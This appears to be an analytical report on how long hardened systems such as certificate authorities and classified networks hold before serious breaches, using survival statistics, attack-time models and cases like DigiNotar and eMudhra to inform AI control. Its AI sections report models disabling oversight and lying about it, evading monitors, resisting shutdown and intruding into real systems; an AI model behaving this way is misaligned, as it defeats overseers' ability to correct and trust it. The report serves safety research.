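# How long hardened computer systems hold before a serious breach, and what the record implies for AI control

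## Hardened systems and the question for AI control

Some computer systems get far more protection than others because a single failure would do great harm to their owners or the public. Governments keep military and diplomatic secrets on separate networks. Certificate authorities lock away the keys they use to vouch for the identity of websites. Cryptocurrency exchanges hold other people's money in a form that a thief can move in minutes, and power stations and pipelines run on control equipment that drives heavy machinery. Attackers have broken into systems of all four kinds, and this report asks how long such systems usually last before that happens. The answer matters to AI developers, who are starting to put safeguards around AI systems that might work against those safeguards. These arrangements are too new to have a long record, so the history of older systems is a possible substitute.

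### What AI control is

AI control is the design of safeguards that keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if the system tries to. Alignment is the attempt to build systems that use their abilities as people intend, and control has to work when alignment has failed. The safeguards include monitors that read a system's outputs, limits on what the system may access, and weaker but more trusted AI systems that check the work of stronger ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, calls the field nascent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda from a meeting of scientists, companies and governments, distinguishes ordinary monitoring, which suits almost any AI system, from control, which concerns powerful systems that "may actively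 undermine attempts to control them".

A misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its developers or users want, is best treated as an opponent that keeps trying. Bengio and colleagues write that such a system might give false information, hide what it has done or resist shutdown in order to keep pursuing those goals. A failed attempt does not remove the goals, so the system has the same reason to try again at the next opportunity. Failure may also make it harder to catch, because when developers penalise a model for evading oversight, its outputs can change to get past the monitor while the unwanted behaviour continues. The safeguard then has to hold every time against a system that has adapted to it. "Trying" here is shorthand for a pattern of outputs and effects, and the argument does not depend on whether an AI system has experiences.

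All this is a standard to design against, and experts disagree about how likely real systems are to match it. Some experts surveyed by Bengio and colleagues think severe loss of control is implausible, because AI systems will never have the abilities or because monitoring will catch them. There is some laboratory evidence of models undermining control, but it is limited. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In February 2026 the same survey found that models showing such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or got caught. By July, Casper and Mindermann were describing behaviour that undermines control as a major practical problem for safety testing, partly because models can now often tell when they are being tested.

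### Five terms

A *hardened system* is one whose owner has spent heavily on defence because its failure would be very damaging. An example is a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for websites) that keeps its signing key in a guarded vault. The definition deliberately leaves out how well the defences work. If "hardened" meant "hard to break", any system that was breached would turn out never to have been hardened, and the failure rate of hardened systems would be zero by definition. The drawback is that the class also includes systems whose owners spent a lot of money badly.

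A *serious breach* happens when an attacker gains the power that the system exists to deny. An exchange suffers one when thieves become able to move its customers' coins, but not when they only copy the staff telephone list. For AI control, the equivalent would be an AI system gaining something its safeguards exist to withhold, such as the ability to copy itself to outside servers.

*Time to compromise* is the time from a stated starting point to a serious breach. An exchange that opened in January 2015 and lost its customers' coins in January 2019 had a time to compromise of four years measured from opening, but perhaps only three weeks measured from the day the thieves began work. A figure is therefore almost meaningless without its starting point, and several ways of measuring are defensible.

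The *hazard rate* is the chance of a breach per unit of time for a system that nobody has yet breached. If 100 intact exchanges begin a year and thieves empty five of them during it, the hazard rate is about 5% a year. Small rates add up. The political scientist Scott Sagan, co-editor of a book on employees who betray high-security organisations, told Stanford News (2017) that such a betrayal may be improbable on any given day and still be highly probable over time. If the daily chance stays at one in a thousand, the chance of at least one betrayal is about 31% over a year and 84% over five.

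A *prior* is the probability a person gives to an event before considering evidence about the particular case. Someone who knows only that a new exchange resembles the 100 above would start with a 5% chance of a breach in its first year, then raise or lower that figure after inspecting the defences. The 100 exchanges are the *reference class*, the set of past cases from which the prior comes. A different reference class, such as exchanges founded by former bank security staff, might lead to a very different prior for the same exchange.

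### Four kinds of hardened system

Four kinds of system have long enough histories, and high enough stakes, to be useful here.

| Kind of system | What it protects | What a serious breach looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Classified networks | Government secrets, on networks kept apart from the public internet | Secrets reach someone with no right to them |
| Certificate authorities | The power to sign the digital certificates by which a browser checks that a website is genuine | An attacker obtains a valid certificate for somebody else's website |
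| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Customers' coins, which anyone with the right secret keys can move | A thief moves the coins |
| Industrial control systems | Machinery in power grids, factories, pipelines and waterworks | An attacker changes a physical process |

The four kinds of system differ in how soon anyone learns of a breach. Stolen coins leave the exchange's accounts, and most cryptocurrencies record the transfer on a public ledger. Copying a secret leaves the original in place, so a spy can read a classified network for years before anyone notices, and some spies may never be noticed. A false certificate works until somebody spots it. An intruder in an industrial system may be able to do damage for a long time without doing any. Breach counts are therefore closer to complete for exchanges than for classified networks, and a low count for classified networks is weak evidence that they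 are safe.

These systems also differ in who attacks them and why. Exchanges attract thieves, while classified networks attract foreign intelligence services. Classified networks also lose secrets to insiders, and Stanford News gives Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden as examples. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, attacks on critical infrastructure are limited because states hold back. If so, the record of industrial systems such as power grids reflects that restraint as well as engineering, and doesn't prove that their defences are strong.

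### From the breach record to AI control

One argument leads from this history to a conclusion about AI. It has three premises and a practical conclusion, which counts here as a fourth premise because it too needs support of its own:

1. Attackers have breached hardened systems at a measurable rate.
2. That rate is a fair starting estimate for safeguards around an AI system.
3. At that rate, the safeguards will fail within the period for which people need them.
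4. Plans must therefore assume failure.

Testing the first premise requires counting both the breaches and the systems that could have been breached. Ten known breaches among 20 systems over ten years is ten in 200 system-years (systems multiplied by years of observation), or 5% a year. Among 2,000 systems, the rate would be 0.05%. The relevant evidence is therefore a list of systems, including those that were never breached, with the date each went into service and the date of any breach. The true rate is higher than the counted one if some breaches never became public. This applies to AI incidents too, and a count of announced breaches would have missed the following cases. Willison (2026), a software developer, recorded in September that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May without any disclosure at the time. Google had judged that its own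 model's intrusions into real companies did not call for a public announcement, because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the target was real and not a simulation.

Whether the rate carries over to AI depends on how able the attacker is, what access it starts with, how many attempts it gets, and what the defender can see and change. Counting breaches cannot settle this. Some serious objections suggest that the human record is too pessimistic a guide to AI, and others that it is too optimistic. Direct tests of AI safeguards would be better evidence than any analogy, but in most tests so far the opponent is not the AI model itself, as it is in AI control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) reports that sophisticated attackers working on a model from outside got past its safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every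 attempt had the same chance and none affected the next, that would mean about 7% per attempt, and at least one of fifty attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Attackers learn as they go, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

Testing the third premise requires calculating the chance of a breach over a specific length of time. At a constant 5% a year, that chance is about 10% over two years and 40% over ten, and it passes one half in the fourteenth year. So at the same annual rate, "will fail" can be badly wrong for a short period and reasonable for a long one. Nobody knows how long AI developers will have to rely on control. They could stop once they had strong proof that a system was safe without it, but Casper and Mindermann write that formal verification, which proves mathematically that software has a given property, cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems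 behave.

The number of safeguards also matters. Bengio and colleagues define defence-in-depth as several independent layers, so that others remain if one fails. Together, the layers can do far better than any one of them if they really are independent, but evidence about their independence has to come from cases in which one flaw defeated several layers at once. Casper and Mindermann point to a gap of this sort in AI oversight, where developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but nobody has verified that the monitors are aligned. One research task they list is to quantify how likely several control methods are to succeed together.

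Whether a probable failure justifies planning for it depends on how bad the failure would be and whether anyone could undo it, so the relevant evidence is what happened after past breaches. An exchange can sometimes repay its customers, and browser makers can stop accepting a false certificate, but a state cannot make a rival forget a secret. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control over AI as a case where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which puts it among the hardest failures to undo. Even a 10% chance of such a failure may be reason enough to plan for it, so the conclusion could stand even if the third premise is too strong.

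"Assume failure" can also mean different things. The mild reading is that developers should limit the damage a breach could do and prepare a response, while the severe reading is that they should not run a system whose escape they could not survive. The mild reading already has support that does not depend on breach rates. Casper and Mindermann made societal resilience one of the four main parts of their 2026 agenda because growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The severe reading is harder to support because it requires a high breach rate, a sound case for applying that rate to AI, and harm that nobody could repair.

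### Earlier lists of high-stakes breaches

Some years ago, people worried about AI began collecting examples of breaches of well-defended targets, mostly out of concern about theft. Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compiled a shared list of high-stakes information security breaches. It includes a campaign between 2011 and 2013 in which Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies, including major defence contractors, and stole designs. The case shows that a determined state can steal from companies across an industry. Calculating a breach rate would also require knowing how many of those companies kept the hackers out, and how long the others had held before they were breached.

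Muehlhauser and a colleague, Claire Zabel, argued in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019) that leading AI projects would face increasingly sophisticated attacks on their intellectual property, by states among others. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.) Theft could put advanced AI in the hands of malicious or careless groups, or speed up a race in which nobody leaves time for safety work. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought there was demand at the time for perhaps 3 to 15 security specialists focused on catastrophic risk, and that demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years. The essay is sometimes mentioned alongside the list, but it does not catalogue breaches or estimate how often defences fail.

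A later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also gives examples of breaches. A model's weights are the learned numbers that encode what it can do, so anyone who copies them has the model. The speaker chose the examples to show what happens when a motivated state wants to steal something that a government or company has strong incentives to protect. They show that such thefts happen, but not how often they fail, because failed attempts are rarely reported. In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research organisation, examined what it would take to protect weights from a range of attackers. It concluded that if AI improves quickly, adequate security will need far more investment than companies seemed likely to make.

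General lists of cyber incidents are longer but have the same gap. A guide from the US Congressional Research Service describes a timeline of significant incidents since 2006, kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The timeline focuses on successful attacks on government agencies and on defence and technology companies, and on economic crimes that cost more than $1 million. Another database in the guide, on attacks against websites, includes an incident only if it is public and has an identified outcome. Both rules make sense for a list meant to raise awareness, but they bias any failure rate calculated from it. Leaving out the systems that nobody broke into makes the rate look too high, and leaving out the breaches that nobody reported makes it look too low.

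## Measuring time to compromise, and how risk changes over time

A list that gave dates for systems that held, as well as for those that were breached, would fix the main fault in lists of breaches. Even then, the measured time to compromise for a single breach can be years, days or minutes, depending on when measurement starts and stops and whether it includes periods when nobody is attacking.

### Different clocks for one breach

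In the invented example from earlier, thieves emptied an exchange in January 2019 after it had been in service for four years, measured in calendar time. The thieves' three weeks on the job may have included only 60 hours of actual work, which is the attacker working time. If they got into a staff computer ten days before they moved the coins, and nobody noticed until the coins had gone, the *dwell time*, meaning the time between an intrusion and its discovery, was ten days. If other thieves emptied the exchange again in July 2019, the time between breaches was six months, although the time to first breach was four years.

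Owners need calendar time for planning, but it is a poor measure of how strong the defences are. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) pointed out that time when nobody attacks a system is irrelevant to its resistance. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, combining skill, education and experience with the time and money spent. Security would then be the probability that a system survives a given amount of effort. Effort is hard to express in a single unit, since nobody knows how many hours of a beginner's time equal one hour of an expert's. Olovsson and colleagues left this question to experiments, and reduced the problem in their pilot by recruiting students with similar skills.

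How long a system survives in calendar time depends on how much time attackers spend on it. A system that takes experts an average of 1,000 hours to breach lasts about ten years if they spend 100 hours a year on it, and about six weeks if they work on it day and night. A breach rate per calendar year therefore applies to another setting only if attackers there put in about as much work each year.

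The time to a first breach is also easy to confuse with the time between breaches. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) defines an average for each. Mean time to first failure is the average time from when a system starts up until it is first compromised. Mean time to breach is the total time that a red team (people who attack a system as a test) spends breaking in, divided by the number of breaches. A team that needs 90 hours for its first breach and ten more hours for another nine has a mean time to breach of ten hours, although the defences held for 90. When a single breach would be catastrophic, the relevant figure is the 90 hours.

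Much of the security industry's timing data covers only what happens after an intruder gets in. Security Today (2026) reported an average "breakout" time of 29 minutes, the time intruders took to move from the first machine they controlled to others. In some cases, intruders began extracting data within four minutes of entry. The median dwell time, or how long an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days in 2025, according to the software vendor Swif, citing the security company Mandiant. These figures help defenders decide how fast they need to respond, but they don't measure how long the defences held before the breach.

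### Systems with incomplete histories

*Censoring* means that a duration is only partly known. It is common in breach records because many systems are still intact when a study ends and some have no reliable starting date. The table shows five invented systems in a study that ends in January 2026.

| System | Went into service | What is known | Time to first breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2015 | Breach in January 2019 | 4 years |
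| B | January 2016 | No known breach by the end of the study | More than 10 years |
| C | Unknown; records begin in January 2012 | First breach in January 2018 | At least 6 years |
| D | January 2014 | Clean inspection in January 2020; intruder found in January 2022 | Between 6 and 8 years |
| E | January 2023 | No known breach by the end of the study | More than 3 years |

An estimate of mean time to compromise should include the years observed on systems with no known breach. Taking six years for C and the midpoint of seven for D, there were three breaches in 30 system-years, or 10% a year. At a constant rate, that implies a mean time to compromise of ten years. Averaging only the breached systems gives about 5.7 years, because it leaves out the 13 years that B and E lasted between them without a known breach. This error grows as systems improve, because most good systems still have no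 known breach when observation ends.

The second calculation assumes that histories end early for reasons unrelated to risk. If an owner retires a system because intruders have nearly got in, counting it as a survivor makes the rate look too low. B may also have had an intruder for years without anyone noticing, since its record shows only that no breach is known.

### What a large breach database records

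Good timing data are much scarcer than reports of breaches. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) wanted real values for how long protection lasts, how long detection takes and how long defenders need to react. They turned to the VERIS Community Database, a public collection that then held 5,856 reports of disclosed breaches. The database has a field called "time to compromise". In Verizon's annual breach report, which draws partly on this database, the term means the time from the start of an attack to the first loss of security.

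Farhang and Grossklags looked at the 1,795 incidents that involved malware or hacking, and only 473 had any timing information beyond the compulsory incident date. Every recorded time to compromise was identical to the incident date, so the field gave no information about how long systems had resisted attack.

Farhang and Grossklags found 150 incidents in the database with an exact discovery time, ranging from ten hours to six years. The mean was 198 days, but a few very long cases pull it up, and defenders had discovered about 72% of the intrusions by then. In one unusually long case, an intrusion at the telecoms company Nortel began in 2000 and took four years to discover and ten to contain. The sample excludes intrusions that nobody has found, some of which may have lasted even longer.

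Farhang and Grossklags treated the time between entry and the removal of data as a rough substitute for protection time, but they had only five exact values, ranging from two days to two months. Better record-keeping would help, but the database would still leave out systems that were not breached.

### Constant, falling and rising risk

Statisticians describe durations with two linked functions. The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that a system has not been breached by time t. The *hazard function*, h(t), gives the hazard rate at time t for the systems still intact. If the hazard is constant, at a value written λ (lambda), then

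S(t) = exp(−λt)

If λ is 0.05 per year, S(10) is exp(−0.5), so about 61% of systems last ten years. The mean time to compromise is 1/λ, or 20 years, but only 37% of systems last that long. Durations that follow this curve have an *exponential distribution*, which means that a system that has lasted 15 years is as likely to be breached in the next year as a new one.

When the hazard changes over time, survival depends on its running total:

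S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

Suppose the hazard is 0.2 in a system's first year and then about 0.033 a year for nine years. The total is 0.5 again, so the chance of lasting ten years is the same 61%. But the chance of a breach in the first year is 18% instead of 5%, and a system that gets through that year faces only about a 3% chance in each later one. If the year with the 0.2 hazard comes last instead, a system that has gone nine years without a breach has an 18% chance of one in its tenth, so its good record is misleading.

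Hazard can fall as defenders find and repair weaknesses, or rise because the software ages, there is more to steal, or attackers are learning. Olovsson and colleagues noted that attackers gain from gradually learning about a system, sometimes without doing anything illegal. Such attackers become more dangerous with each hour of work, even if no attack has succeeded.

A group's average hazard can fall even when no system in it becomes safer. A group might contain 50 weak systems with a hazard of 0.5 a year and 50 strong ones with a hazard of 0.02, for an average of 0.26. After three years, about 11 weak systems and 47 strong ones would remain unbreached, with an average hazard of 0.11. The average would have dropped because most of the weak systems had been breached. So a long record without a breach is some evidence that a system belongs to the strong group, but it doesn't show that systems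 become safer with time.

### Student attackers

Some evidence for a constant hazard comes from experiments at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson analysed data from these experiments and proposed that an attacker goes through three phases. In the learning phase, attackers know too little to succeed often. In the standard attack phase, they work through familiar methods, and breaches come much more quickly. Once those methods run out, they enter the innovative phase, where they have to invent new ones and success becomes rare again. In a companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson described an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system, and they attributed any breach in the learning phase to luck.

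In the standard attack phase, the times between breaches were roughly exponential, as they would be if the hazard were constant. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the mathematics that engineers use to model component failure might also work for security. That would be convenient, because a single number would then describe a system's resistance.

However, the result covers only part of the process. In this account the hazard is low at first, high and constant in the middle, then low again. The times recorded are active attackers' working time, mostly between breaches. The targets were also not hardened. The group's earlier pilot used 22 ordinary Unix workstations, set up as the vendor recommended, and the attackers were students who already had accounts and physical access to the machines. Owners of hardened systems spend much of their money on stopping familiar methods of attack, so their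 attackers may spend most of their time in the innovative phase, for which Jonsson and Olovsson reported no exponential pattern.

### Malware alarms on office computers

*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2013) draws on far more data, covering the intrusions that security software detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years.

In these data, a Pareto distribution fitted the time to first compromise better than an exponential distribution did, and a log-normal distribution was the better fit for the time between compromises. Both allow for many short durations and a few extremely long ones. In the simplest Pareto distribution, the hazard is inversely proportional to the time already survived, so a computer that has gone two years without a compromise has half the hazard of one that has gone one year. The log-normal hazard rises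 at first and then falls.

A careless user's laptop has a higher hazard than a careful user's. A mixture of computers with different constant hazards can produce a Pareto curve, just as the mixture of weak and strong systems above produced a falling average, so the curve does not show that each computer became safer with age.

Data of this kind are weak evidence about hardened targets. An alarm records when software recognised a malicious program, which may be long after the program arrived. Much malware spreads to whoever opens the wrong file, whereas a foreign intelligence service chooses its target and adapts to the defences. An infected office computer is also much less serious than a breach such as the theft of a signing key. Skilled intruders often need no malware. Swif cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that 82% of the detections it investigated in 2025 involved no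 malware, because the intruders used valid passwords and trusted routes into the network.

A low number of alarms is just as hard to interpret. If security software finds almost nothing on a company's servers, the company may have defended them well. But people may also rarely open email attachments on a server, or the software may have missed the attackers who were good enough to get in.

*Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process* (2017) compared five large organisations and found that detections came in clusters. In three of the five, the pattern clearly departed from a constant-rate process. The suggested explanation is a threshold in analysts' knowledge. If analysts find many infections soon after they learn to recognise one, a cluster of detections reflects what they have learned rather than more attacks.

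### Estimating time from known vulnerabilities

Engineers have tried to calculate the time to compromise where nobody has measured it. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues built a model at Idaho National Laboratory for a single component, such as one server in a control system (*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, 2005). The model includes three ways for the attacker to get in, and its main inputs are the number of known vulnerabilities on the component and the attacker's skill, from novice to expert.

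The quickest is to use a ready-made exploit, meaning a working method of taking advantage of a vulnerability. The probability that the attacker already has one that fits is

P₁ = 1 − exp(−vm/k)

where v is the number of known vulnerabilities on the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has, and k is the total number of vulnerabilities in a public database, which was then 9,447. A novice has 50 exploits and an expert 450. This route takes one working day on average, whatever the attacker's skill. McQueen and colleagues admitted that they chose the figure "somewhat arbitrarily", after comparing the Chalmers experiments, in which a pair of students needed about four hours, with a security specialist's remark that preparing a serious attack takes a few days.

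An attacker with no suitable exploit has to find or write one for a known vulnerability. Each try takes 5.8 days, the average delay at the time from the announcement of a vulnerability to the appearance of code to exploit it. Experts can exploit 100% of vulnerabilities, so they need only one try. Novices can exploit 15%, so they usually need several tries and may fail altogether. These percentages come from one expert's judgement of 20 vulnerabilities.

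If that fails, or if the component has no known vulnerabilities, the attacker must wait for a new one or find one. In the model, new vulnerabilities appear at a constant rate, one every 30.42 days on average, and the exploit takes another 5.8 days. The constant rate is based on *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, in which Rescorla could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a steady rate over long periods, but did not show that they do.

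The expected time to compromise, T, is an average of the three times, weighted by how likely the attacker is to need each route:

T = P₁t₁ + (1 − P₁)(1 − u)t₂ + (1 − P₁)ut₃

The terms t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the mean times for using a ready-made exploit, making one, and waiting for a new vulnerability. The term u is the probability that the attacker cannot exploit any known vulnerability. For an expert facing a component with 19 known vulnerabilities, P₁ is about 0.60 and u is zero. The expected time is therefore 0.60 × 1 day plus 0.40 × 5.8 days, or about 2.9 days.

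McQueen and colleagues applied the model to a small industrial control system before and after security improvements. A scanning program found 154 serious holes before the improvements and 21 after, a reduction of 86%. But the quickest route to the target, called the dominant attack path, went through a component whose known vulnerabilities had fallen only from 19 to 11. The table gives the estimated days needed to compromise that component.

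| Attacker's skill | Before (19 known vulnerabilities) | After (11 known vulnerabilities) | If none were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

The times rose by 15% to 43%. McQueen and colleagues report 13% to 30% because they divided the added days by the new time instead of the old one. Either way, removing most of the holes added little time, because an attacker needs only one good route.

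For some attackers, the gain is even smaller when measured over the whole attack. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006), in *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System*, added one day for reconnaissance and a final step in which the attacker takes control of equipment in the field. They put the final step at two days for an expert and 60 for a beginner, and assumed that the security improvements affected neither reconnaissance nor the final step. With the improvements, an expert's total time rises from 5.9 days to 6.8, or about 15%, and a beginner's rises from 74.2 days to 76.2, or less than 3%.

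According to the last column of the table, an expert would compromise even a component with no known vulnerabilities in three weeks. This estimate follows from the assumption that usable new vulnerabilities appear every month or so, not from observed attacks, so it does not show that hardened systems last three weeks in practice. The model also describes a single component that the attacker can reach, whereas a hardened system may put several barriers in the way.

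McQueen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not validated the estimates and that exploits are not spread evenly over vulnerabilities, although the formula for P₁ assumes they are. The model also treats different components as independent even when they share a vulnerability, and it does not account for how intensely an attacker works. It is more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for predicting when either will be compromised.

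Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski (2018), in *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, also identified several flaws in the mathematics and proposed a revised version. According to *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*, by Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, one flaw concerned the expected number of tries before an attacker finds a vulnerability they can exploit. The original formula counts exploitable vulnerabilities in whole numbers, but 15% of 19 vulnerabilities, the share a novice can exploit, is 2.85.

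Zieger and colleagues made every quantity in the calculation continuous. They replaced the four skill levels with a continuous scale and used a β-distribution (a flexible curve over a fixed range) to describe how skill varies among attackers. They also used published severity scores to reflect how hard each vulnerability is to exploit. Their version gives separate times for four kinds of compromise: reading data, altering data, making a system unavailable, and running the attacker's own code.

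They reported more realistic predictions than the original model gave, using the vulnerability database of a national computer emergency response team. The revision repairs the formula and uses better information about software flaws, but a vulnerability database does not record how long attackers took to break in, so checking the estimated number of days against real break-in times would still require timed attacks. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt have since adapted the original model to industrial equipment.

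## Latent flaws and late discovery: certificate authorities

Vulnerability models estimate when an attacker could break a system, which may be long before anyone does. Certificate authorities are useful for studying that gap because outsiders can inspect the certificates they issue and date their failures.

The certificate for a bank's website is a file that ties the bank's web address to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the file with its own secret key. The makers of browsers and operating systems run *root programs*, which decide which authorities their software trusts. In general, any trusted authority can sign a certificate for any website, so a bank that uses a careful authority is still exposed to the mistakes of a careless one in another country. An attacker who has a false certificate and can intercept the bank's traffic can pose as the bank and read what its customers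 type.

Three events in the life of such a system are easy to confuse. It becomes breakable when a flaw appears that would let an attacker in, it suffers a breach when an attacker uses a flaw, and later somebody may discover the breach. A flaw that nobody is known to have used is a *latent flaw*. Time to compromise therefore has two parts:

time to compromise = time until the system becomes breakable + time until an attacker succeeds

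A long time to compromise may mean that the defences were sound for years, or that they were unsound and no capable attacker had noticed.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch company founded in 1998, issued certificates for websites and for many of the Dutch government's online services. Its systems looked hardened. Staff could enter the room that held its main servers only through interlocking doors, with a hand scan and a PIN. Nobody could connect to the signing servers directly from the internet, and two people had to approve each request for a certificate.

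*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the security company Fox-IT's investigation of the 2011 breach of DigiNotar, a certificate authority. An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the network that held the signing servers on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. Staff noticed on 19 July, when they repaired a routine automated test that had stopped working and found that the certificates issued did not match DigiNotar's records.

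DigiNotar's staff revoked the false certificates they found, and by the end of July they believed they had contained the incident. They had missed a certificate for Google's sites. On 28 August a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted a browser warning on a Google support forum, and the breach became public. By then somebody had been using the certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. Most browser makers had withdrawn their trust in the company by early September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

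Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had controlled all eight signing servers and tampered with the signing logs stored on them, so a lack of suspicious entries was not evidence that nothing had happened.

DigiNotar had existed for about 13 years when the intruder arrived, and it held for another 23 days. Nobody knows when it became possible to breach. The intruder exploited a known vulnerability in one web server's software, but the record doesn't show when DigiNotar became exposed to it. Staff also had to insert a smartcard before the signing keys would work. Some keys must have been active during the intrusion, since the false certificates needed them. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had activated them, so they could have been active for a day or for years.

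### Comodo

In March 2011, three months before the intrusion at DigiNotar, an attacker obtained false certificates from Comodo, a much larger authority. According to Google's notes on the certificates its browser blocks, these resulted from the compromise of a partner. Authorities often let other companies sell certificates or check applicants, so the system's defences include those partners, even if their own security is much weaker.

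An outsider had exposed the risk from Comodo's partners more than two years earlier. *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, describes how the owner of a rival authority obtained a certificate for mozilla.com in 2008 from CertStar, a company that checked applicants for Comodo but made no checks in this case. The incident showed that an outsider could get a false Comodo certificate without attacking Comodo's own servers. It was a different failure from the 2011 break-in, so it does not establish how long the flaw used in that attack had existed.

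Comodo's time to compromise can be measured from when Comodo went into business or from when the partner joined. If the partner had joined recently, the first measure overstates how long the weakest part of the system held. The usual account does not include the date it joined.

The two breaches of 2011 were also connected. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that a script on one of DigiNotar's servers contained a signature that investigators had also found after the Comodo breach. Serrano and colleagues report evidence linking the same hacker to attacks on two more authorities, StartCom and GlobalSign, and possibly on a third, KPN. One person may be responsible for several of the known breaches of certificate authorities.

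### eMudhra

In the most recent case, the flaw can be dated exactly, but there is no known breach. Browser makers began trusting eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, in 2018, according to MK's *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*. On 30 April 2025, eMudhra generated keys for 24 *intermediate certificates*, and eight of those keys provided almost no security. An authority uses intermediate certificates for everyday signing so that its most important key can stay locked away.

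A secret key of this type should be a random number more than 100 digits long. Markovic (2026) reported in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that each of the eight keys was smaller than 256, and one was the number 4. Anyone could work out a key from the public certificate in under a second by trying every possibility. eMudhra blamed a faulty script, which had made a second, weak set of keys with labels similar to those of the good keys.

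A researcher known as Wayne found the flaw on 17 October 2026 while checking a shared database of authorities' certificates. He proved it by signing a short message with each key. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates the same day, eMudhra revoked them on 18 October, and Mozilla made the incident public on 20 October. Two days later, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reported that eMudhra was leaving the global market for website certificates.

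Cisco Talos' *Compromised eMudhra intermediate certificates* (2026) reported no sign of malicious use as of 21 October. The evidence for this is strong only for the main browsers. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, the public logs that Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari rely on contained no certificates from these intermediates, so an attacker could not have deceived users of those browsers. A lot of other software never checks the logs, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against it.

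The table shows how much the measured time depends on the events chosen. DigiNotar's first row starts in 1998, when the company was founded. Browsers began to trust it at some later date, so 13 years is an upper limit.

| Interval | DigiNotar | eMudhra |
|---|---|---|
| Start of service to first serious breach | At most about 13 years | No known breach in about 8 years |
| Start of service to the system becoming breakable | Unknown | About 7 years |
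| Creation of the faulty keys to their becoming breakable | Does not apply | None |
| Attacker's first entry to first false certificate | 23 days | No known attacker |
| First false certificate, or first day of the flaw, to discovery | 9 days | 535 days |
| Discovery to public disclosure | 40 days | 3 days |

A breach study ending in September 2026 would have counted eMudhra as intact for about eight years. For nearly a fifth of that time, anyone who examined the right certificates could have recovered its keys and signed certificates for any website. eMudhra still has no serious breach on its record, because the only people known to have recovered its keys were researchers.

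There may have been an early warning. On 29 May 2025, eMudhra published lists of cancelled certificates for six intermediates but signed the lists with the wrong keys. Another authority, Sectigo, pointed this out on 5 June, according to a report on Mozilla's public bug tracker (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025). The later entry on the weak keys (Mozilla Bugzilla, *eMudhra*, 2026) links to that report, although the link alone does not prove a common cause. If there was one, a symptom of the flaw was visible for 16 months before anyone diagnosed it.

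In May 2025 Sectigo, formerly called Comodo, *cross-signed* all eight intermediates, meaning that it also vouched for them. Software that trusted Sectigo would therefore accept them even if it did not recognise eMudhra. This left the company exposed to a failure at another organisation, as it had been fourteen years earlier when its partner was broken into.

Other latent flaws have led to false certificates. In 2011 the Turkish authority TÜRKTRUST mistakenly gave two customers intermediate certificates, which can sign certificates for any website, instead of ordinary ones. More than a year later, according to Serrano and colleagues, someone used one of them to make a false google.com certificate for a device that inspected web traffic in a Turkish government office. The original mistake came to light only when Google noticed the false certificate. TÜRKTRUST said there was no evidence of unethical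 use.

### The hijacked registries

An authority can follow every rule and still sign a certificate for the wrong person. Before signing, it asks applicants to prove that they control a web address, for instance by answering an email sent to that address. The authority looks up where to send the email in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. In October 2026, attackers hijacked three country-code registries, each of which keeps the master records for all addresses ending in one country's code.

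Whoever controls a registry can redirect the addresses under it, pass an authority's test and receive a valid certificate. The directory fails, even though the authority's keys, staff and software all work as designed. A false certificate obtained this way is a serious breach, but a count of hacked authorities would leave it out, so a breach rate per authority understates the danger to websites.

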